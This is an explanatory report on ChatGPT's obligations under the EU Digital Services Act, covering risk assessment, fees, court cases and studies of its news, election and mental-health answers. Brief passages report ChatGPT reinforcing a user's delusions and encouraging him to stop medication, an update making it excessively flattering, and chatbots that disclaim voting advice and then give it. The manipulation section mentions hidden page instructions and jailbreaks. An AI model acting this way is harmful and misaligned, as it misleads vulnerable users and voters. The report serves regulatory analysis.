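The duties in Article 36 apply only if the Commission makes a decision during a crisis, which the law defines as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Commission cannot act alone, because the European Board for Digital Services must first recommend a decision. The Commission can then require OpenAI to:

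- assess whether ChatGPT contributes significantly to the threat, or is likely to;
- identify and apply effective and proportionate measures against that contribution;
- report on the assessment and on the effect of the measures.

OpenAI chooses the measures. If the Commission finds them ineffective or disproportionate, it can consult the Board and order OpenAI to review them, but OpenAI still makes the choice. The required actions can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. The Commission must also publish the decision.

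If a dangerous new disease spread across Europe and ChatGPT repeated medical advice that health authorities had withdrawn, the Commission could order OpenAI to find out how often this happened and act on it. OpenAI might make ChatGPT search official sources before answering questions about the disease, or display a notice from health authorities above the answers. A social network would more likely limit the spread of particular posts, but a chatbot has no common feed to adjust. It may also phrase the same bad advice differently for each person, so OpenAI would have to test many possible questions to know whether its measures worked.

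The Commission's register lists no crisis decision against any designated service up to 6 November 2026, so OpenAI has little precedent to follow. It can still prepare by deciding who would handle such an order.

### The supervisory fee

Article 43 requires each service's annual supervisory fee to be proportionate to its number of users in the EU. The register lists 159.1 million users for ChatGPT, 119 million for Bing and 364 million for Google Search, so a strictly proportional fee for ChatGPT would be about a third higher than Bing's and a little under half of Google Search's.

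Article 43 also caps the total a company pays at 0.05% of its worldwide net income (profit after all costs) in the previous financial year. A company that made €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, however many users it had, and a company that made a loss would pay nothing.

OpenAI made large losses in 2024 and 2025. If it also makes a loss in 2026, it should owe no fee for the following year, even though ChatGPT is one of the larger services in the tier. It could still be fined despite a loss, because the law caps fines as a share of turnover, not profit.

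Under the cap, profitable companies may have to cover the cost of supervising unprofitable ones. Meta objected to this when it challenged its own fee in court. TikTok brought a separate case, and on 10 September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the Commission's decisions on both companies' fees for 2023.

The court held that the Commission should have set out its method of counting users in a delegated act, not in its individual decisions on the companies. The fee depends on user numbers, so the method is an essential part of the calculation. A delegated act is a type of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. To avoid a gap while the Commission corrected the fault, the court kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to a year after its judgments became final.

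Any valid replacement must therefore set out the method for counting users in a delegated act. The cap keeps OpenAI's fee at zero until the company is profitable. After that, the method will affect the fee, especially if the Commission has to choose between counting only ChatGPT's search users and counting everyone who uses the product.

### OpenAI's preparations and a possible court challenge

OpenAI's only known comment on its preparations is a general statement in August that they were under way. OpenAI may have appointed a head of compliance without announcing it, since Article 41 requires it to give the name only to the Commission and the Irish coordinator.

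OpenAI is not known to have challenged the designation in court, and the time to do so has probably passed. EU law gives a company two months from notification to ask the General Court to annul a decision, plus a standard ten-day extension. For a notification on 31 August, that period ended around 10 November. The court usually takes some weeks to publish notice of a new case, so a challenge filed near the end of the period might not be public yet.

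Challenging the designation would not have postponed the deadline automatically. Pinsent Masons mention that Amazon and Zalando contested theirs. In September 2023, Amazon persuaded a judge to suspend its duty to publish an advertisement repository, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that order in March 2024. The General Court dismissed both companies' main cases in 2025.

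Zalando argued that many of its customers bought only its own goods and should not count as users of a platform. The court let the Commission count them all because Zalando could not show which customers had seen only its own goods. Zalando's argument would have helped OpenAI even less, because OpenAI's search users alone far exceed the threshold. OpenAI would have had to argue that ChatGPT is not a search engine, after its spokesperson had said that ChatGPT search operates as one.

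A company that misses the time limit for challenging a decision in court generally cannot challenge that decision later, for example when appealing a fine. If OpenAI did not sue, it has probably lost the chance to dispute that ChatGPT belongs in the tier, but it can still argue about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers.

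## How the systemic risk assessment works

Article 34 of the DSA requires OpenAI to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" any systemic risks in the EU that come from ChatGPT's design, functioning or use. The assessment must be specific to ChatGPT, not a general paper on the dangers of chatbots. OpenAI's safety measures follow from this assessment, so they will probably not address a risk that it misses.

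The DSA doesn't define "systemic risk". Article 34 lists broad categories, which leaves "significant room for interpretation", according to DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*. One wrong answer from ChatGPT is hardly systemic, but a tendency to give thousands of people the same kind of wrong answer could be, especially if it comes from how OpenAI built the product.

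Suppose a woman who has had a stroke takes a blood thinner to prevent another one. She bruises easily and asks ChatGPT whether she can stop taking it. ChatGPT searches the web, reads several pages and writes an answer with links. If the answer wrongly tells her that stopping is safe and she stops, she could have a second stroke.

### The four categories of risk

OpenAI must examine at least these risks:

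- the dissemination of illegal content through the service;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, in particular human dignity, private life, data protection, free expression and media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

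The question about the blood thinner belongs mainly in the fourth category, but also partly in the second, because the woman has told ChatGPT about her health.

The first category is the hardest to apply to a chatbot. A social network spreads a post by showing it to many people, whereas ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that ChatGPT has no followers or reposts, but they see a comparable risk in its ability to produce illegal material on request and adapt it to the user's level of understanding. The wording of the law partly supports them. Illegal content means any information that breaks the law, whoever wrote it, and Article 34 uses the word "dissemination" alone, whereas the definition of a platform adds "to the public". OpenAI could reply that showing an answer to one person is not dissemination.

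Much of the harm a chatbot can do comes from legal content. Under Recital 84, in the text published by the Council of the EU, companies should also consider information that is not illegal but contributes to the risks, including misleading content. Bad advice about a blood thinner would usually fall into this category. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* lists other subjects the assessment may need to cover, including invented citations, election misinformation and conversations about mental health.

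### The parts of ChatGPT that OpenAI has to examine

Article 34 requires OpenAI to consider whether and how five factors influence each risk: recommender systems and "any other relevant algorithmic system", content moderation, the terms and conditions and their enforcement, advertising systems, and data practices. Whether ChatGPT has a recommender system in the legal sense doesn't matter here, because the phrase "any other relevant algorithmic system" covers the rest of the product.

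The table applies the factors to the woman's question.

| Part of ChatGPT | Factor in Article 34 | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | Algorithmic systems | ChatGPT answers from its training and repeats medical guidance that has since changed |
| Choosing sources | Algorithmic systems | It relies on a page from a seller of food supplements and passes over the medicines regulator |
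| Writing the answer | Algorithmic systems | It leaves out a page's warning against stopping suddenly |
| Citing | Algorithmic systems | It links to a respected hospital whose page does not support the advice |
| Memory | Data practices, algorithmic systems | It recalls that she distrusts her doctor and slants the answer to please her |
| Filters and refusals | Content moderation | It fails to recognise a dangerous question, or refuses to give information she needs |
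| Rules of use | Terms and conditions | The terms warn against replacing professional advice, but the answer reads like professional advice |
| Advertisements | Advertising systems | An advertisement for a herbal alternative appears below the answer |

Improving one part of ChatGPT can make another part more important. For example, if OpenAI makes ChatGPT search more often, its answers will depend less on old training data and more on the quality of the pages it finds. Some search results come from outside providers, whose ranking OpenAI may not fully understand. OpenAI still has to assess the effect of these results because they are part of how its own service functions.

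Memory could also protect the woman. If she mentioned her stroke in an earlier conversation, ChatGPT could use that to give a much firmer warning. OpenAI would have to test both possibilities, which it cannot do by putting single questions to a new account. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a New York Times investigation of a case in which ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop his prescribed medication and take more ketamine.

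Vermeulen and Lemoine think the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources and citations affects the visibility of publishers, because Article 34 mentions media pluralism. They also expect OpenAI to account for its advertising system, since the company announced advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe only weeks before the designation.

### Manipulation and differences between countries

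The assessment must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service. Recital 84 gives fake accounts and bots as examples, which are more relevant to a social network than a chatbot. Someone who wants to influence ChatGPT's answers can instead publish web pages that it is likely to find. Website owners already tailor their pages to appear in its answers, according to Lorente and Gardhouse. The supplement seller could do this openly, or hide instructions in the page that only a machine would read. Users can also manipulate ChatGPT with "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get around its safeguards.

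Article 34 also requires OpenAI to assess how the rapid and wide spread of harmful material affects the risks. ChatGPT cannot make an answer go viral, but it can repeat the same mistake in many private conversations. Other users don't see those conversations, so they cannot correct the mistake as they might under a public post.

OpenAI must take account of regional and linguistic differences, including those specific to one EU country. Good medical answers in English are little evidence that ChatGPT answers well in Estonian or Maltese, because it may find fewer reliable medical pages in those languages. It might use American pages instead, even though drug brand names and official guidance can differ between countries. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT's answers to the same question in all 24 official EU languages and have local doctors check them.

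### Severity and probability

Article 34 requires companies to consider how severe and how probable each risk is, but gives no formula. Recital 79 suggests asking how many people the harm could affect, whether it is irreversible and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation.

Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) describes one way to turn this into a method. Google wrote 42 "risk statements", each describing one possible harm in plain language, and applied 39 of them to its search engine. For each statement, it:

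1. identified what could cause the harm and what data it needed;
2. scored severity, based on how many people the harm could affect and whether anyone could reverse it;
3. scored probability, based on how likely and how frequent the harm was;
4. combined the scores into an "inherent risk", meaning the risk without any protective measures;
5. assessed its existing measures and estimated the "residual risk" that remained.

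Google gave severity more weight than probability, so a rare but grave harm ranks above a common but minor one. This matters for the woman's question about her blood thinner because most answers would probably be safe, but a stroke is often irreversible. The number of people asking also matters. If, for illustration, 100,000 people in the EU asked such a question each month and ChatGPT answered 99% of them safely, 1,000 people a month would still get dangerous advice.

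Inherent risk, the risk a service would pose without protections, is hard to estimate for a chatbot. Google calls the estimate theoretical because it never runs its services without protections. With ChatGPT, it is also unclear what counts as a protection. OpenAI trains its models to be cautious about medical questions, and that training could count either as a protective measure or as part of the product's design. If OpenAI counts it as design, the inherent risk will look smaller and the remaining measures will seem to have less risk to reduce.

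### Consultation and records

Under Recital 90, companies should base their assessments on the best available scientific evidence and test their assumptions with the groups most affected. Companies should also involve users, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. For medical questions, OpenAI could ask pharmacists and patient groups which mistakes worry them most. Google mostly drew on meetings and research its teams had already arranged, and sorted the findings by risk statement.

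Under Recital 85, the supporting documents that OpenAI must keep include the underlying data, data from tests of its algorithms and information on how it prepared the assessment. Tests of a chatbot are harder to document because its answer to the same question can change from one day to the next. To show later how it tested the question about the blood thinner, OpenAI would need to keep the exact wording, the model version, the memory settings, the web pages that ChatGPT retrieved and the reasons for each score.

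Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) records that its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), found that Google complied with Article 34 "in all material respects". EY nevertheless recommended that Google document the reasons for its risk scores well enough for an auditor to repeat the rating, and explain more clearly how each factor in Article 34 influenced each risk. Google replied that it had made both improvements in its 2025 assessment.

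### Assessments before a launch

OpenAI must assess the risks every year, and also before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks it has identified.

The DSA does not define a "critical" impact. The European Commission omits the word from its summary of the duty, which refers only to new functionalities "likely to have an impact" on the risks. The law's wording prevails, but the summary suggests that the Commission would not set a very high threshold.

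Because the duty refers to the risks "identified pursuant to this Article", it also depends on how thorough the first assessment was. If that assessment omitted emotional dependence, OpenAI could argue that a new companion feature had no critical impact on any identified risk. The Commission would presumably answer that OpenAI should have identified the risk.

For ChatGPT, likely triggers include:

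- advertisements in a new format or on new subjects;
- memory that draws on many more past conversations;
- a change of search provider, or of the rules for choosing sources;
- an agent that buys medicines or books appointments for the user;
- a mode with fewer restrictions for adults, or a separate version for teenagers.

It is harder to say whether a new model is a new "functionality". OpenAI releases models every few months, and it could argue that a better model behind the same text box is not one. A sensible reading would include changes in behaviour, at least when OpenAI replaces the default model, because a new model can change the risks more than any new button. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. The update had no visible new feature, but a more flattering chatbot is more likely to tell the woman that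 she is right to stop her medicine.

The word "critical" means that the law does not require a full assessment of every release, which would be a heavy burden. OpenAI could briefly screen each release with the same test questions and carry out a full assessment if the results change markedly. It would be wise to record its reasons when it decides that an assessment is unnecessary.

The Commission has enforced this duty before. In April 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. The app rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU and in August 2024 made a binding commitment not to bring it back. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the social network. That case is closer to ChatGPT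 because it concerns an AI model's output.

A company must complete its assessment before a launch, but it does not need the Commission's permission to go ahead. Google submitted an assessment before it brought AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the links in Google Search, to Europe. It launched the feature in several EU countries in March 2025. The Commission was still reviewing the assessment in August, according to MLex's *Google’s AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says* (2025). By October, AI Overviews were available in every EU country except France, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025).

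OpenAI may also have to publish such assessments. The second yearly report of the European Board for Digital Services (2026) says that companies must send them to the regulators and publish them along with that year's other reports. Competitors and journalists could then learn, after some delay, which launches OpenAI considered risky enough to assess.

### Generative AI in the assessments of Google and Microsoft

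On 14 March 2024, before that year's elections to the European Parliament, the Commission sent requests for information about generative AI to Google Search and Bing, the two search engines already covered by these rules, and to six social media and video services. It asked how they dealt with invented facts, the viral spread of deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. It also requested internal documents on risk assessments covering elections, illegal content, minors, mental well-being and several other subjects. The questions covered the creation of AI content as well as its spread, so the Commission already regarded what an AI system writes as part of a search engine's risks.

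Microsoft's answer did not satisfy the Commission. On 17 May 2024 it ordered the company to hand over internal documents and data on Bing's Copilot chatbot and AI image generator. Microsoft had ten days to comply or risk a fine of up to 1% of its yearly turnover. OpenAI should expect similar questions before major elections, and would struggle to answer them that quickly without well-organised records.

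Google's 2025 assessment covers AI Overviews in about a page. According to the assessment, the feature uses Google's ordinary ranking systems and bases its summaries closely on high-quality web pages. Before writing a summary, the system checks whether the user is asking for hateful, sexual or violent material, or for information about private individuals. Google also tested the feature by trying to make it fail, and drew on lessons from the earlier launch in the United States.

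Google concludes that these methods make invented facts "very rare", but that page gives no error rate and no breakdown of errors by language or subject. Google does give figures elsewhere in the report, such as its finding that a warning shown to people searching for child abuse images reduced further searches of that kind by 15%. A comparable figure for AI Overviews would have let readers check the claim about invented facts.

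The most useful part of Google's report for the blood thinner question is about ranking. Google gives special weight to quality on topics that could seriously affect someone's health, finances or safety, so a summary based on those results draws on better sources. OpenAI would need to show that ChatGPT has an equivalent safeguard when it chooses sources, and that this safeguard still works when ChatGPT relies on another company's search results.

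OpenAI cannot use one of Google's main arguments. Google accepts some remaining risk from harmful pages because it thinks people who clearly want to find something on the web should be able to find it. It applies stricter rules to features such as highlighted excerpts, because users may trust them more than a plain link. Almost everything ChatGPT produces resembles such a feature. The woman sees one confidently worded answer in OpenAI's own product, and the links are secondary.

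Microsoft publishes its assessments of Bing, and the Board used these and Google's assessments as sources for its 2026 report. The report treats generative AI mainly as a factor that makes other risks worse. For example, it describes AI tools that help criminals groom children or write fake reviews. It also mentions concerns about chatbots and the mental well-being of minors. The Board states that nothing in the report is guidance on complying with Article 34, and it does not identify any company's approach as good practice.

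In 2023 the Commission published its own assessment of Russian disinformation on several social networks, using the framework of Article 34. The law firm Arthur Cox thought the Commission wanted to show large companies how much detail their first assessments should contain.

### Criticism of the first assessments

In March 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign groups, reviewed the first published assessments in its *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025). It mainly criticised companies for writing a lot about what users do but too little about their own design choices, and for publishing too little data to show whether their measures worked. OpenAI would make the same mistake if it concentrated on jailbreaks, because risks also arise when people use ChatGPT as OpenAI intends, like the woman asking about her medicine.

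EY found a more specific gap in Google's pre-launch assessments. It recommended that Google's template record whether a new function changed the overall risk and include space for the factors in Article 34. The audit covered the year to 31 May 2025, during which AI Overviews reached Europe. The recommendation raises doubts about how thorough the template was, but it does not prove that Google assessed AI Overviews poorly.

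The campaign group AlgorithmWatch complained that the details of Google's assessment of AI Overviews remained obscure. In September 2025 it joined media organisations in a complaint to Germany's regulator. The complaint called the feature a "Traffic Killer" for independent media. The groups feared that people who read a summary would no longer visit the sites that supplied the information.

Italian newspaper publishers made a similar complaint to AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator and Digital Services Coordinator. Google told AGCOM that AI Overviews and its chatbot-like AI Mode are integrated functions of Google Search, use the same ranking systems and still send valuable traffic to publishers. This did not fully resolve AGCOM's concerns about media pluralism. In *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026), AGCOM asked the Commission to examine both features under Articles 34 and 35, and noted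 that the German regulator had made a similar request. AGCOM also cited Article 27, although that article applies only to platforms.

These referrals request an investigation and are not findings against Google. They show that a national regulator can question a company's claim that an AI feature is just a better form of search. That claim would be weaker still for ChatGPT, which has no traditional page of results beneath its answer.

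*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a study of the Board's first report, found the report lacking in several areas and called for a more critical examination of what companies write. This criticism points to a basic weakness of the system. OpenAI itself decides which risks to look for, how to score them and how well its own measures work, and the audit and the Commission's supervision come later.

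### The overlap with the AI Act

OpenAI also assesses "systemic risk" under the AI Act, where the term has a different meaning. There it applies to the most capable general-purpose models (those that can perform many tasks). The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on the models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

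| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | The service that people use | The model, in whatever product it appears |
| What brings the duty | Designation, based on 45 million monthly users in the EU | High-impact capabilities |
| Typical concerns | Illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, health, minors | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation |
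| When the company assesses | Yearly, and before critical new functions | Throughout the life of the model |

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed, sets out the typical concerns under the AI Act. Bad advice about a blood thinner fits poorly among them because it does not depend on unusually advanced capabilities, and a weaker model would probably give worse advice. Under the DSA, the same advice is a clear example of a public health risk because so many people use ChatGPT. Help with making a biological weapon would be a risk under both laws.

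Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to keep companies from doing the same work twice. The DSA's risk-management rules apply to a model that a company has built into a designated platform or search engine. The company should then be presumed to meet the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

The presumption will probably help OpenAI only a little. It works in one direction, so complying with the AI Act does not show that OpenAI has complied with the DSA. It also appears only in a non-binding recital. A DSA assessment of ChatGPT does not cover the products of other companies that buy OpenAI's models. It is also disputed how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. If OpenAI argued that the designation covers only search, it would reduce its work under the DSA but weaken its claim to the presumption for the rest of ChatGPT.

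The law firm Burges Salmon thinks the two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other, and expects companies to need substantial work to find where they overlap, as it writes in Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. OpenAI can still reuse some of what it already has:

- **System cards** report safety tests of new models, including factual errors and resistance to jailbreaks. The card for GPT-5 gave error rates with and without web browsing, which is close to what a DSA assessment needs.
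- **The Preparedness Framework**, OpenAI's policy on severe dangers, is useful for public security. It does not deal with ordinary medical advice or media pluralism.
- **The Model Spec** sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. It can explain design choices, but it is no evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in practice.
- **HealthBench**, a set of 5,000 test conversations about health, scores answers against criteria that doctors wrote. It could provide a starting point for questions about medicines.
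- **Reports on banned accounts** describe how people have used ChatGPT for fraud and political influence campaigns, which helps with the part on deliberate misuse.

Most of these documents describe a model or the people who misuse it. For the woman's question, OpenAI also needs to test the whole process that produced the answer, including which pages ChatGPT chose and what it remembered about her, in each language in which OpenAI offers the service.

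## Evidence on ChatGPT's risks and the measures that could reduce them

Article 35 of the DSA requires OpenAI to respond to each systemic risk it identifies with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and that fit that risk. OpenAI must also give "particular consideration" to how its measures affect fundamental rights. A filter that blocked dangerous medical advice but also refused to answer half of all ordinary questions about medicines would probably not meet that requirement.

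Researchers have tested ChatGPT's answers about news and elections several times, but most of the evidence about ChatGPT and users' mental health comes from OpenAI. Nearly all the studies tested models that OpenAI has since replaced.

### The measures in Article 35

Article 35 lists eleven kinds of measure, and companies may choose among them or use others. The drafters clearly had social networks in mind, but most of the measures have equivalents for chatbots.

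| Measure in Article 35 | What it could mean for ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Change the design or functioning of the service | Show the source beside each claim |
| Change the terms and conditions, or their enforcement | Ban custom GPTs that pose as doctors |
| Change content moderation | Act faster on reports about shared conversations |
| Test and adapt algorithmic systems | Put the same election questions to ChatGPT in every EU language before a vote |
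| Change the advertising system | Show no advertisements beside answers about suicide |
| Strengthen internal testing, records and supervision | Let a safety team delay the release of a model |
| Work with trusted flaggers, whose reports of illegal content get priority | Take reports from child protection hotlines |
| Work with other companies through codes of conduct | Join the EU's code on disinformation |
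| Give users more information | Warn that an answer about a developing story may be out of date |
| Protect children, for example with age checks and parental controls | Estimate users' ages and restrict some answers for minors |
| Mark realistic fake images, audio and video | Label the images that ChatGPT generates |

The Commission can also issue guidelines that recommend measures against a particular risk. It must consult the public first and consider the consequences for fundamental rights. It issued guidelines on elections in spring 2024. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission said a company that departs from them must show that its own measures work equally well.

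In the part of its election guidelines on generative AI, the Commission recommended that companies base AI answers about elections on reliable sources as far as possible, such as the electoral authorities, and warn users that the answers may contain errors. It also wanted them to test their systems for election risks and measure how accurate the answers are. OpenAI will need such measurements soon, because France elects a president in spring 2027, a few months after the duties begin.

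### News answers based on web search

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of ChatGPT as a news source. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which can search the web, the same 30 questions. The questions came from real searches and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists then rated them without knowing which assistant had written each one.

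ChatGPT gave 678 of the answers, and 36% of them had at least one significant problem. The headline figure of 45% is the average for all four assistants, and Gemini's 76% pushed it up. The EBU also published the raw counts, which show where ChatGPT went wrong:

- 160 answers (24%) had a serious sourcing problem, such as a link to a page that did not support the claim, or no source at all;
- 135 answers (20%) contained a serious factual error;
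- 68 answers (10%) left out context that a reader needed;
- 28 of the 262 answers with direct quotations (11%) seriously misquoted someone.

In 61 of the 135 answers with serious factual errors, ChatGPT misreported an article by the broadcaster it cited. Better ranking of search results would not have been enough to prevent these errors, because ChatGPT already had a reputable source. OpenAI would also have to check the finished answer against the pages it cites.

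The test differed from ordinary use in ways that could have made ChatGPT's results better or worse. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted the blocks for the test. This gave ChatGPT better access to good journalism than usual, but the request may also have caused some of the sourcing errors. The broadcasters were also judging how a competitor for their audience used their own work, although their project teams checked every significant problem the journalists recorded.

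The age of the model is a bigger limitation. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time, and OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5 before the study came out. Assistants improved between the BBC's own two rounds of testing, with the share of answers that had significant problems falling from 51% to 37% across the four products. The broadcasters still relied on the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's yearly survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

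OpenAI's main safeguard is linking to sources. A spokesperson told the BBC in February 2025 that ChatGPT helps people find good journalism through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution", DW reported. But links protect only readers who open them, and the EBU's sourcing figures suggest that some of those readers would not find the claim in the linked source.

Assistants could also admit more often that they do not know. The four assistants in the study refused to answer only 17 of its 3,113 questions, which included extra ones on local topics. They did worst on fast-moving stories, where the facts are often still unclear. The EBU asked AI companies to publish their error rates by language and country. If OpenAI published these rates for its current models, they would largely show how far the 2025 findings still hold.

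### Election questions

In the most recent large test, researchers asked seven chatbots questions about how to vote before the US midterm elections of November 2026. About 14% of the answers collected in October were wrong or outdated, as were one in ten of ChatGPT's (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Many of these errors were harmless. *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that 5.9% of all answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, and that OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

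The results come from one country with unusually complicated voting rules, so they do not apply directly to Europe. EU studies have mostly examined instead whether ChatGPT can tell people which party suits them.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group, tested this three weeks before Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026. For *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), researchers wrote five sets of political views, each exactly matching one party's positions. They gave each set to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and asked either whom to vote for or how closely the views matched each party. They made each request ten times, which produced 200 answers in total.

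The preliminary results covered the two main parties. When the views were those of Tisza, the main opposition party, ChatGPT never named Tisza as the best match and mentioned it in only two of ten answers. In half the answers, it pointed to the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of entering parliament. When the views were those of the governing party, Fidesz, ChatGPT identified it in half the answers. The scores also varied widely for the same set of views. In one case, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialist party at 25–35% in one run and 60–70% in another.

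Tisza later won a two-thirds majority. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* summarises the final study and does not claim that the chatbots affected the result.

Liberties did not report which model it used or whether ChatGPT searched the web. ChatGPT seems to have relied on old training data, because it often discussed parties that were not standing in 2026 and missed Tisza, Hungary's most popular opposition party, which rose to prominence only in 2024. If so, OpenAI could fix much of the problem by making ChatGPT search before it answers any question about a coming election. If ChatGPT did search and still missed Tisza, requiring a search would not be enough.

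Other European tests also found skewed advice:

- **Netherlands, October 2025.** The data protection authority compared four chatbots, including ChatGPT, with two established voting advice websites. Two parties, the far-right PVV and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, came out on top in over 56% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). In Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the split is 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.
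- **Denmark, April 2026.** Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave a newspaper's candidate test from the 2022 election to several language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. All the most popular chatbots favoured certain parties, and their general leaning was centrist or left of centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).
- **Spain, November 2026.** Chatbots mostly avoided recommending a party, but Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026).

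The direction of the bias differs between countries, so a single correction for "left-wing" or "right-wing" answers would not work. The Danish researchers also tested models outside ChatGPT. The models may behave differently inside it, because OpenAI adds its own instructions and web search.

Liberties wants companies to stop giving personalised voting advice unless they can meet high standards of accuracy and consistency, and to send voters to official sites and established advice tools instead. Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, OpenAI had ChatGPT refer people with questions about voting to the Parliament's election website. In the Hungarian test, however, the chatbots rarely pointed to better sources. They often said they could not advise on voting and then did so anyway, which Liberties thinks may have made the advice look more trustworthy.

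Refusing to give voting advice would also have a downside. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Saproza (2026) gave the policy preferences of 6,022 Germans to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For most of them, following its advice would have brought their vote closer to their own views, and people with little education or little interest in politics gained the most. But the model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended two left-wing parties. The study did not test ChatGPT, but it shows that biased advice can still help many voters. OpenAI would have to take this into account before deciding that a refusal was proportionate.

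### Mental health and emotional reliance

The evidence on mental health is about chat, often in long conversations, and has little to do with web search. OpenAI's duty under the DSA to act on this evidence therefore depends partly on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, which is unresolved.

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated the percentage of weekly users who showed signs of serious trouble. It also tested an updated version of GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, against older models. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had then.

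| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Acceptable answers in hard tests: August GPT-5, then October GPT-5 | Clinicians' finding: October GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% | 39% fewer bad answers |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% | 52% fewer bad answers |
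| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% | 42% fewer bad answers |

The rates are worldwide, and OpenAI did not break them down by country or language. If they held in Europe, every 100 million weekly users would include about 70,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 150,000 with signs of suicidal planning. Some people appear in more than one row. At such low rates, even a good detection system wrongly flags many healthy people. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change a great deal as its methods improved.

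The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since some of its users would be unwell anyway. To assess ChatGPT's contribution, OpenAI needs to know whether talking to it eases or worsens people's distress.

A randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI came closer to answering that question. In early 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, every day for four weeks. Those who used it more reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and socialised less with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the link may exist because lonely people talked to it more.

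OpenAI has introduced safeguards in ChatGPT that offer crisis hotlines, suggest breaks during long sessions and pass some sensitive conversations to a more careful model. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. It later reported that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long, difficult conversations. It also promised to test every new model for emotional reliance, as it already did for suicide and self-harm.

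The hard tests show why an outside check would be useful. When GPT-5 became the default model in August 2025, OpenAI said it gave over 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. By October, a test using conversations OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty showed that the August version acceptably handled only 27% of those about psychosis, mania and similar problems. The two results can both be true, but readers could not have guessed the second from the first announcement.

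In these tests, an answer counts as good if it follows OpenAI's own rules for such conversations. Clinicians who judged the answers agreed only 71–77% of the time, so even experts often differ on what ChatGPT should say. No one has yet proven that better answers lead to fewer crises. OpenAI could study this with health services, or at least report how many people opened a hotline link. It also needs to provide working local hotline numbers, since the US hotline in its published example doesn't help someone in Lisbon or Tallinn.

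### Minors

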